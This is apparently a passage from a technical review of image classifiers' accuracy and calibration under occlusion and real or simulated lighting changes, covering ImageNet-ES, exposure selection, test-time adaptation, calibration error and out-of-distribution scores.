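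On real video, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 when the tracked object was fully visible to 0.53 when less than a third of its usual area remained. It still drew a box for the object in 99% of the 138 heavily hidden frames, and 94% of those boxes missed the object by He's measure. In the three clips that contained a second object of the same kind, the box never landed on the tracked object in any of the 39 heavily hidden frames.

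## Experiments with changed light

Researchers can change the light in an experiment by editing image files, adjusting a camera or switching a lamp. Editing is the cheapest method. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, contains ImageNet photographs altered with blur, noise, changes in brightness and other digital edits. It became a standard test of robustness.

### What editing a file leaves out

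Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, and the number that arrive in a fixed time varies at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

A pixel showing the side of a bus might receive 10,000 photons at noon and 100 at dusk. The random variation, or noise, is 1% of the signal at noon and 10% at dusk. Dividing the noon photograph's pixel values by 100 makes it as dark as the dusk photograph but leaves the noise at 1%, apart from rounding. Brightening the dusk photograph doesn't remove its noise, because the noise grows along with the signal.

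Overexposure loses information in another way. If white paint and the pale lettering on it are both brighter than a pixel can record, they both get the maximum value, and no later edit can separate them. Baek and colleagues point out that the signal the sensor records limits what later processing can achieve.

### A screen photographed in a dark room

To test real changes in light and exposure, Baek and colleagues made a dataset called ImageNet-ES (ES stands for environment and sensor). They displayed 2,000 pictures, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, on a large screen in a completely dark room. A camera photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off.

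In each lighting, the camera took five photographs on automatic exposure and one at each manual setting. There were 27 manual settings for the 1,000 test pictures and 64 for the other 1,000, for a total of 202,000 photographs. The 27 settings combined three sensor sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. The brightest combination amplifies the same scene about 160,000 times as much as the darkest, and some photographs lost the features needed to recognise anything.

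The table gives accuracy on the test pictures for seven of the 11 networks.

| | Original file | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with heavy digital edits in training | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
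| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The researchers used the correct labels to find the best manual setting, so the last column shows what a camera could have achieved with a perfect choice of setting. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, performed better with that setting than OpenCLIP-h did with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

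Most networks did worse with automatic exposure than they did on average across the manual settings, even though some manual settings produced nearly useless photographs. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cameras setting exposure to look good to people. The dark room may also have contributed, since a camera that measures the black surroundings along with the screen could overexpose the screen, but the experiment did not test this.

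### Separating the lamps from the exposure

Bad lighting caused little of the fall from 86.3% to 32.2%, as ResNet-50's results under the two lighting conditions show.

| | Lamps on | Lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Five best manual settings | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Automatic exposure | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Five worst manual settings | 4.5% | 6.2% |

Changing the exposure while keeping the picture and the lamps the same changed accuracy by more than 70 points. Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the network. At a fixed manual setting, switching the lamps changed it by up to 18.2 points, presumably because the camera did not adjust to them.

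Photographing a screen also reduces accuracy by itself, since the camera records a displayed copy of the picture. At the best manual setting, ResNet-50 was 6.2 points below its accuracy on the original files, which is a rough upper limit for this loss. DINOv2-g was 0.5 points below. That setting recovered 47.9 of the 54.1 points that ResNet-50 lost under automatic exposure, so most of the loss came from the exposure.

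The small effect of the lamps does not generalize to ordinary objects. Unlike a parked bus, a screen emits its own light and remains visible in a dark room.

### Training with edited and real photographs

Training on altered pictures often makes a network more robust to similar alterations. Baek and colleagues compared digital alterations with real ones by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on several sets of pictures. For the heavy digital alterations, they used AugMix and DeepAugment, which had already improved results on ImageNet-C. For the real alterations, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the part of ImageNet-ES that they did not use for testing, leaving out the most distorted photographs.

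| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped and flipped only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With simple and heavy digital edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, plus all the digital edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on heavily edited digital images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points and slightly lowered it on ImageNet-ES. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points and barely affected ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a network will remain accurate under real changes of exposure. The ImageNet-C figures are also averages over all its alterations, so they don't show accuracy under brightness changes alone.

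Two details complicate this comparison. The real training photographs came from the same room, screen and camera as the test photographs, so the network may have learned some peculiarities of that setup. Also, in the earlier table, a ResNet-50 trained with the same heavy edits scored 53.3% under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list a larger pretraining collection for the network trained with heavy edits, so its advantage may come from the extra pictures, the edits or both.

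### Confidence compared with newer warning scores

Baek and colleagues tested five of the many scores designed to flag out-of-distribution images, using EfficientNet-B0 on the 54 combinations of lamps and manual settings. A useful score should mark photographs as less familiar at settings where the network makes more errors.

Plain softmax confidence and ODIN, a score derived from it, followed accuracy fairly well, while three newer scores followed it less closely. The most striking failure was ViM, which gave photographs higher familiarity ratings as accuracy approached zero and so accepted many that the network had mislabelled. Yet ViM was the best of the five at flagging unfamiliar kinds of object. The researchers suggest that work on these scores has focused on new objects and neglected familiar objects that look different.

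Confidence may work well here because badly exposed photographs produce weak features, which would fit the drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues observed. But each point in this comparison averages 1,000 photographs, so the comparison does not show how many individual errors were still made with high confidence.

### Printed pictures under six lightings

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with printed pictures, which reflect light as most objects do. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of glare-resistant plastic and photographed each sheet under six lightings, which differed in the brightness of two lamps and the side the light came from. They left out the condition with both lamps off because the photographs would have been black. In each lighting, they took 27 photographs of each sheet with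 the same manual settings as before and five with automatic exposure. The resulting 192,000 photographs form ImageNet-ES Diverse.

The table averages the results of 12 networks on the screen and on the prints. Lens is the researchers' own method for choosing a camera setting.

| How the camera setting was chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
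| One fixed setting for everything | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Ideal setting for each picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The same networks averaged 90.7% on the original files. The researchers used the correct labels to find the fixed and ideal settings. The ideal setting gives a network 27 chances at each picture, so its score can exceed the one on the original files.

Classifiers were much less accurate on prints than on the screen, but the choice among the six lightings again made little difference under automatic exposure. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each lighting with a version of CLIP, which was 87.6% accurate on the original files and between 34.9% and 39.4% accurate on the prints, depending on the lighting. Even under the best lighting, accuracy fell by 48.2 percentage points, more than ten times the 4.5-point difference between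 the best and worst lightings.

That common loss could come from printing, the camera's automatic exposure, or the dim room. The higher scores at other settings show that exposure accounts for much of it. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) compares 20 of the pictures across four capture methods to address the remaining ambiguity.

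### Choosing the photograph with the highest confidence

Lens photographs the same scene at several camera settings, runs the classifier on every photograph, and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. If x_p is the photograph taken at setting p, and P(c | x_p) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, the chosen setting is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \max_{c} \; P(c \mid x_p)$$

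The method needs no correct labels and does not change the network. On prints, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% under automatic exposure to 43.3%, and DINOv2-g's from 62.8% to 82.9%. When Baek and colleagues replaced confidence with out-of-distribution scores such as ViM, accuracy on the screen photographs fell for all four networks tested. A ResNet-18, for example, reached 73.8% with confidence and at most 53.4% with the other scores.

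Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, too long for a moving car. Using only the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds cuts this to 0.16 seconds. With those settings, ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed on the screen but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on prints, probably because short exposures collect too little light from a dim surface.

On prints, Lens raised average accuracy from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%. A single fixed setting reached 58.3%, so most of that gain did not require adapting to each picture. But finding that setting required labelled pictures, and the setting did much worse than Lens on the screen.

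### How Lens selects confident errors

Lens scores 17.5 percentage points below the ideal setting on prints and 9.8 points below it on the screen. The gap consists of cases where at least one photograph led to the correct label, but Lens chose another that led to a wrong one. Since Lens always takes the highest confidence, the network must have been at least as confident in the wrong label as in any correct label it gave for that picture.

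Baek and colleagues attribute this gap to overconfidence and warn that the method can fail with poorly calibrated networks. They don't report the confidence of the wrong choices. Some photographs may have been chosen at only 40% confidence because all the others scored lower, so these cases can't be counted as confident misrecognition at a 90% threshold.

Choosing the highest of many confidences also favours rare, overconfident errors. Suppose one photograph of a bus gives the correct label with 90% confidence, and each of the other 26 has a 2% chance of giving a wrong label with more than 90%. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one error would win is

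$$1 - 0.98^{26} \approx 0.41$$

Photographs of the same bus are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but more photographs give such an error more opportunities.

Im and colleagues compared the features of the photographs that Lens chose from the prints with those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The features were usually similar when the network labeled the photograph correctly. The mislabeled photographs fell into two groups, and the larger group had features further from the ordinary ones. Lens, which selects by confidence, had therefore often chosen photographs that the network represented abnormally.

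Their alternative compares features in the network's first three layers with typical values from ImageNet. For a candidate photograph i, it calculates

$$S_i = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\lVert \mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\rVert^2\right)$$

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the features in layer l, s marks the typical values, and L is the number of layers. The method keeps the five photographs with the highest scores, makes cropped and flipped copies of each, and discards the copies with the most uncertain predictions. The remaining copies vote on the label, and each vote counts equally, however high its confidence.

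This method reached 67.3% accuracy on prints. Choosing five photographs by confidence and voting in the same way reached 66.8%, and choosing only one by confidence reached 65.1%. Voting therefore improved accuracy more than the new score did. The choice of layers mattered far more, since using only the last layer reduced accuracy to 20.0%. Early layers respond more to brightness and texture, while the last layers respond mainly to the kind of object, so a score from the last layers may be a poor measure of whether the exposure is normal.

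### Photographs that suit a network but not a person

Some of the photographs that networks labelled most accurately look very dark or washed out. In the 2024 screen experiment, the best settings for accuracy sometimes produced pictures so light that the objects were hard to make out. The researchers found some photographs from the worst settings easier to interpret.

In the experiment with prints, Baek and colleagues compared photographs selected by Lens with ones that look better to people. Under three of the lighting conditions, a ResNet-50 trained on images with heavy digital edits correctly labelled between 63.9% and 66.5% of the photographs Lens selected. Its accuracy was between 20% and 48.6% on automatic exposures and on photographs taken with a setting that suited human eyes.

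For the human side of this comparison, the researchers relied on their own impressions of selected examples. They did not have a group of people label the photographs, whereas Kassaw and colleagues did so in their study of hidden objects. A photograph that looks black on a display can also contain small differences between pixel values that a network can use, as in the heavily dimmed photographs that Geng and colleagues tested.

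The reverse case matters more in practice. If a photograph looks clear to a supervisor but its exposure is poor for the network, the supervisor has no visible reason to doubt the label. The best exposure also depends on the network. Baek and colleagues found that the same setting could give one network high confidence and another low confidence in the same scene.

### Correcting a picture after the camera has taken it

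Most systems receive a single photograph and cannot obtain another. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled photographs it receives. Baek and colleagues tested three such methods with a ResNet-18 on photographs taken with automatic exposure. On the screen, accuracy fell from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On prints, it rose from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%. Lens did much better, but it had the advantage of choosing from 27 photographs.

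Im and colleagues tested seven other adaptation methods with CLIP. These methods make altered copies of a picture and use them to improve the prediction. Adding copies with different brightness, colour and saturation lowered accuracy on the screen photographs for all seven. On prints, accuracy stayed almost the same or fell slightly. The copies imitated other exposures but could not restore detail missing from the original.

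Correcting an image can work better when the change is reversible. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoCaL, which looks for the most typical version of an image before classifying it.

1. The system makes many versions of the picture, for example with different colours or contrast.
2. CLIP and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, score how typical each version looks. Both models have learned from huge collections of ordinary pictures.
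3. The system gives the most typical version to the classifier.

The score is an energy, in which lower values mean a more typical picture:

$$E = \gamma_1\,(\alpha \cdot \text{mean logit} - \beta \cdot \text{max logit}) + \gamma_2\,E_{\text{generator}}$$

The logits come from CLIP, and the last term measures the generator's error in predicting the noise that the system added to the picture. The other letters are constants that weight each part.

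FoCaL raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points on pictures with shifted colours and 4.1 points on pictures with altered contrast. For the largest alterations, the gains reached nearly 15 and 12 points respectively. Methods built for correcting colour still did better. The researchers had made the alterations digitally, so a version close to the original was often among the candidates, which may not be the case for a photograph taken in real darkness.

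Singhal and colleagues also used a relighting program to make 2,000 pairs of street scenes, each with a day version and a night version. The CLIP part of the score was better for the day version in 91% of the pairs. The experiment didn't test whether the classifier then labels the objects correctly, and the researchers caution that a method can give the same answer in every lighting and still be wrong. The CLIP part of the score is also better when the top logit is high, so the method may have the same problem as Lens and choose a version of a bus that strongly resembles a lorry.

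### Teaching a network about the light

Standard training encourages networks to ignore lighting, but their features still contain information about it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify the camera settings of ImageNet-ES photographs from the features of existing vision models, with accuracy well above chance. Changing the exposure therefore moves an image in feature space, even when the object stays the same.

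Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, tried making a network represent the light explicitly. In a simulated house, a virtual camera recorded views from about 102,000 positions, each under ten lightings. The simulation traces the paths of light rays, so shadows and reflections change realistically. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 without object labels, using two tasks.

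The content task brings together the features of pictures taken from nearly the same position, whatever the light. The lighting task brings together pictures with the same lighting, whatever they show. Training reduces the sum of the two penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{content}} + \alpha L_{\text{light}}$$

One part of the network's output is used for the content task and a smaller part for the lighting task. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new final layer to recognise objects.

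Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 20.2% with the content task alone to 21.7% with both tasks, and to 21.9% when the two parts of the output overlapped slightly. Giving half of the output to lighting lowered accuracy to 19.4%. These scores are low because the network learned its features only from the simulated house. On ExDark, a collection of real photographs taken in poor light, object accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 28.9%, while accuracy at identifying the type of lighting rose from 50.1% to 52.8%.

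Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with edits to brightness, contrast, saturation and colour instead of simulated light. The lighting task then added only about 0.4 points on pictures of the house and 0.5 points on ImageNet photographs, both within the normal variation between runs. The tests used a smaller set of labelled pictures than the main experiment, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Even so, the result, like those of the ImageNet-ES experiments, suggests that edited pixels are a poor substitute for real light.

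### Road signs by day and by night

Night photography on real roads involves glare, motion blur and sensor noise as well as darkness. For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) used phones and a cheap action camera to collect about 10,000 night photographs from roads in six Indian districts. About 6,000 of the photographs contain signs.

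Systems trained only on daytime signs did badly on these photographs. The researchers measured detection and classification separately. One detector, YOLO-TS, had a mean average precision of 5.31%. This measure runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds objects, labels them correctly, and ranks correct boxes above false ones. A score this low means the detector rarely produced a usable box with the right label, so many of its failures were probably missed detections.

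The classifiers labeled signs that had already been located. Their macro-precision was between 54% and 71%. This is the share of a label's uses that were correct, averaged over all labels. Mishra and Lone do not report how confident the classifiers were when they were wrong.

Adding night photographs to the training set raised both measures above 90%. The improvement persisted when the researchers added only as many night photographs as there were daytime ones, so a larger training set does not explain it. Darkness may not explain all of the original failure, because the daytime photographs came from a different collection, and differences in cameras, roads and kinds of sign could also have contributed.

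The collection also has a class called "unknown" for signs that annotators could not identify because of glare, blur, distance or an obstruction. A classifier with this class can label a sign "unknown" instead of naming it. The researchers removed photographs in which glare or blur made it impossible to make out any sign, so their results do not cover the worst conditions on the road.

Simulated night images may not be a good substitute for real night photographs. Mishra and Lone note that programs that turn day pictures into night ones often add unrealistic details and miss effects such as glare. They cite an earlier study in which tests on converted pictures did not accurately predict performance on real night photographs.

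### Multimodal models in low light

Multimodal models also lose accuracy on dark pictures. *DarkQA* (2025) tested several of them on indoor scenes with simulated low light, including realistic sensor noise. Accuracy fell in a similar way for all the models as the light decreased. On the darkest pictures, they did worse than they would have with only the question and no picture, which suggests that they drew wrong conclusions from noise or shadows.

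Brightening the pictures with an enhancement program improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones. A system that enhances every picture could therefore misclassify some that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

*SynDORBench* (2026) found a sharper drop in performance between day and night. It measured F1-score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Many models scored above 0.8 by day, but none reached 0.8 at night. A night-vision enhancement recovered part of the loss. Smaller models in the Gemma 3 family tended to beat larger ones overall, although some mid-sized models showed promise at night. An F1-score does not distinguish missed objects from false alarms, and neither benchmark's accuracy figures measure how confident the models were in their errors.

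### Shadows on solid objects

Both ImageNet-ES collections consist of flat pictures. Moving a lamp can brighten one side of a print, but it cannot lengthen the shadow of a bus's mirror or put the front of the bus in shade, because the original lighting is fixed in the picture. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the screen leaves out how light interacts with three-dimensional objects, and the prints have the same limit.

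The searches for harmful shadows on road signs do not measure how often ordinary shadows cause errors, and few images have labelled shadows. *ShadowCast* (2026) studied networks that assign a class, such as road or building, to every pixel of an aerial photograph. None of its three test collections marked where shadows fell, so the researchers outlined the shadows by hand in ten photographs from each. They could then score the networks separately on shadowed and lit areas.

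*Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) isolates the effect of a shadow more directly. It extracts an object's shadow by comparing real photographs of a scene with and without the object. The researchers then make one version with the correct shadow, one without a shadow, and one with the object and its shadow mirrored together, so that the shadow doesn't match the light in the rest of the scene. They use these pictures to test whether models can reason about shadows. Asking a classifier to name the object in each version and recording its confidence would show whether the shadow itself causes errors.

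*SpatialCast* (2026) includes real photographs of 20 scenes with one lamp on at a time. The objects and camera stay in place while the direction of the light changes, as an experiment on recognition would require. However, its 200 questions about these photographs are about how the light has moved, not what the objects are.

An older collection, small NORB, does have object labels, with 48,600 greyscale pictures of objects from many angles under six lightings. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) uses it to train networks on the two medium lightings and test them on the two darker and two brighter ones. The comparison measures accuracy but not confidence, and it groups the lightings by brightness, so it does not isolate the effect of shadow direction.

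## Whether a classifier's confidence warns of these errors

Most of the experiments on occlusion and lighting measured only accuracy. Whether confidence drops along with accuracy is a question of calibration, which researchers have studied mainly on digitally altered photographs and pictures from new sources.

### Calibration error in a worked example

In symbols, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

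$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of pictures, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of correct labels in the bin, and conf is the classifier's average confidence in the bin. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures of vehicles taken by day and 1,000 taken at dusk.

| Confidence bin | Pictures by day | Average confidence | Correct | Pictures at dusk | Average confidence | Correct |
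|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 58% | 300 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 78% | 300 | 0.80 | 55% |
| Above 0.9 | 700 | 0.97 | 95% | 400 | 0.96 | 80% |

By day every gap is 0.02, so the ECE is 0.02. At dusk the ECE is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 0.18.

In this example, average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.79 at dusk, but accuracy falls much further, from 88% to about 60%. If confidence had stayed at its daytime level, the ECE would have been at least 0.29. The classifier is overconfident in both cases, but a rule that refuses every label with confidence below 0.9 stops 600 of the dusk pictures in the table, and it would stop only 300 if confidence had not fallen.

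ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. If half the pictures show buses, a program that answers "bus" with 50% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which penalises uninformative predictions too.

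### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. The distortions imitate noise, blur, weather and digital damage, so the results apply more to lighting changes than to partial occlusion.

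The table compares an ordinary network with three remedies. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number fitted on unaltered images. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the altered versions met or exceeded.

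| | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method tested as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and slightly altered photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortions. It was still better than no correction on photographs, but worse than no correction on a set of advertising data. Ensembles performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage does not come simply from their size.

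A two-class example shows why temperature scaling fails when lighting changes. Suppose the typical gap between the logits is 6 by day, which gives a confidence of 0.998, but only 92% of predictions are correct. A temperature of 2.46 lowers confidence to 0.92. At dusk the gap shrinks to 4 and accuracy falls to 70%. The same temperature gives a confidence of 0.84, better than the uncorrected 0.98 but still too high. The right temperature for dusk would be 4.7, which engineers cannot find without labelled dusk pictures.

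### Calibration under realistic changes of source

Tests with digital distortions may be a poor guide to how classifiers handle other changes, as the ImageNet-ES results suggested for accuracy. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used eight datasets in which the change came from new sources of images. Hospitals had changed their scanners or tissue stains, wildlife cameras stood in new places, known classes included unfamiliar varieties, and drawings replaced photographs. None of these datasets isolates occlusion or lighting.

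The researchers trained 420 models. Some started from random weights, using six architectures. Others started from large pretrained models, including DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, MAE and, for medical images, BioMedCLIP. The classifiers that started from pretrained models were better calibrated under shift, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. A check on model size indicated that pretraining explained the improvement.

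Two changes to training worked well together. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one. With C classes and smoothing λ, the target becomes

$$(1-\lambda) + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

With λ = 0.05 and 17 classes, the target was about 0.953. Entropy regularisation penalises the network for concentrating its probability on few classes. The combination was more reliable than either method alone. Among models trained from scratch and left uncorrected, it had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight collections. On two collections of everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

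The best correction for a single trained network used photographs of textures unrelated to the task. The researchers added about one texture for every ten ordinary images when fitting the temperature, and labeled each one as equally likely to belong to any class. Plain temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. The textures probably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary images often got worse.

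Ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. For shifted images, correcting each network's confidence before averaging worked better than correcting the average, and adding textures often made the ensemble worse. An ensemble of pretrained models, each corrected on ordinary images, was the most reliable choice overall.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every strength of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test images are again small photographs with digitally added corruptions.

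### Networks that begin underconfident

Some newer networks are instead underconfident on ordinary images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older architectures with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which had extensive pretraining. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's higher ECE came from underconfidence.

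On corrupted photographs, the older networks' calibration worsened as usual, while the newer networks' calibration improved even as their accuracy fell. The newer networks had been underconfident, so the rise in their confidence relative to accuracy brought it closer to the right level. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

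Correcting the underconfidence can remove this accidental protection. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest corruption strength and by 0.034 at the highest. An engineer who checked only ordinary photographs would see an improvement and deploy a network whose confidence was less reliable in bad conditions.

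The advantage of the newer networks also depended on their training. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error. They suggest that the networks did well on ImageNet because they had been pretrained on vast numbers of similar pictures. Developers of a medical or industrial system may not have a comparable collection.

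### A fall in confidence that is too small to notice

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) directly measured calibration under occlusion by clouds in satellite images. It tested networks that label every pixel of the ground by combining ordinary images with radar, which works through cloud. Some of the strongest existing networks were consistently overconfident in cloudy areas. A new network, designed to account for disagreements between the two kinds of image, had confidence close to its actual accuracy. However, all these networks had a second view of the ground, which a phone or doorbell camera lacks.

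The top logit's lead over the next one can also shrink a long way before confidence falls below a practical threshold. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) reports that three classifiers had median confidences on test images of above 0.99999 for CIFAR-10, 0.9996 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.994 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the lead was typically 14.4. In a two-class network, confidence drops below 0.9 only when the lead is under 2.2. By that calculation, shade could remove four fifths of the typical lead and still leave confidence above 0.9.

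In He's study of hidden groceries, some detectors' average confidence fell as the target disappeared, while another's barely changed.

### Three scores for unfamiliar images

Many researchers have looked for a better warning than confidence. Their methods score each image and flag it as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold using familiar images, for example so that the method accepts 95% of them.

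Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the confidence used so far, and the detector flags an image if it is too low.

The energy score is the measure that Akhavan Attar and colleagues recommended, with the opposite sign. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives its usual form, with z_k as the logit of class k:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Lower values mean a more familiar image.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits.

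1. From the training images, calculate the average features μ_c of each class c.
2. Calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around these averages and which features vary together.
3. For a new image with features h(x), find the distance to every class average, counting a difference as small if training images often vary in that direction.
4. Keep the smallest distance, and flag the image if it is too large.

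The squared distance is

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The toy classifier of buses and lorries shows how the scores differ. Its class averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 95% of familiar images have a squared distance below 6.

| Picture of a bus | Features | Label | MSP | Energy | Squared distance |
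|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, in daylight | (1, 0) | Bus | 0.98 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Half the light | (0.5, 0) | Bus | 0.88 | −2.1 | 6.25 |
| Windows behind a blank wall | (0, 0) | Tie | 0.50 | −0.7 | 25 |
| Windows behind a container | (0, 1) | Lorry | 0.98 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Ten times the light | (10, 0) | Bus | 1.00 | −40 | 2,025 |

All the scores flag the blank wall. Only the distance flags the extremely bright picture, where the ReLU theorem predicts high confidence. The distance also narrowly flags the bus in half light, although its label is correct. None of the scores flags the bus behind the container, because its features are identical to those of a typical lorry.

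### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that problems like this cannot be solved with a better formula. Their argument has four premises.

Training rewards only features that separate the trained classes. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without representing what makes a dog different from both.

*An unfamiliar object can therefore have features typical of familiar ones.* The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features lay almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the trained classes with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. No rule applied to these features can tell dogs from cats where the features do not differ.

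*Even when some features separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, the detector has no way to identify those features in advance.* A network may have hundreds of features, of which only a few are useful for this. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most useful features, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice for one collection made detection worse on others, and in practice the features must be chosen before the detector encounters the unfamiliar objects.

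*Uncertainty about an image's label is different from uncertainty about whether the image is familiar.* An ordinary ImageNet photograph with several objects may have several reasonable labels, so low confidence is appropriate even though the image is familiar. Scores based on logits separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also get confident labels. Across 14 networks, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

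A score can therefore work as designed and still fail to show whether an image is unfamiliar. The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error rate above 5% on a difficult collection, and detectors without such examples did worse.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign recognition system for vehicles with 41 sign classes. The system labelled two unfamiliar boards "direction" with 50% and 52% confidence. These were hesitant errors, since both fell below its 60% threshold. But it mislabelled another unfamiliar board with confidence well above the threshold. That board was a blue rectangle with white text and had about the same proportions as the direction signs in the training set. The system's filters for low-confidence or small signs could not stop this error,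 because the sign was large and the confidence high.

### How much applies to shade and coverings

Dogs and unknown road signs are semantic shifts, meaning no available label is correct. A bus at dusk has a correct label, so it is more useful to ask whether the classifier chose that label.

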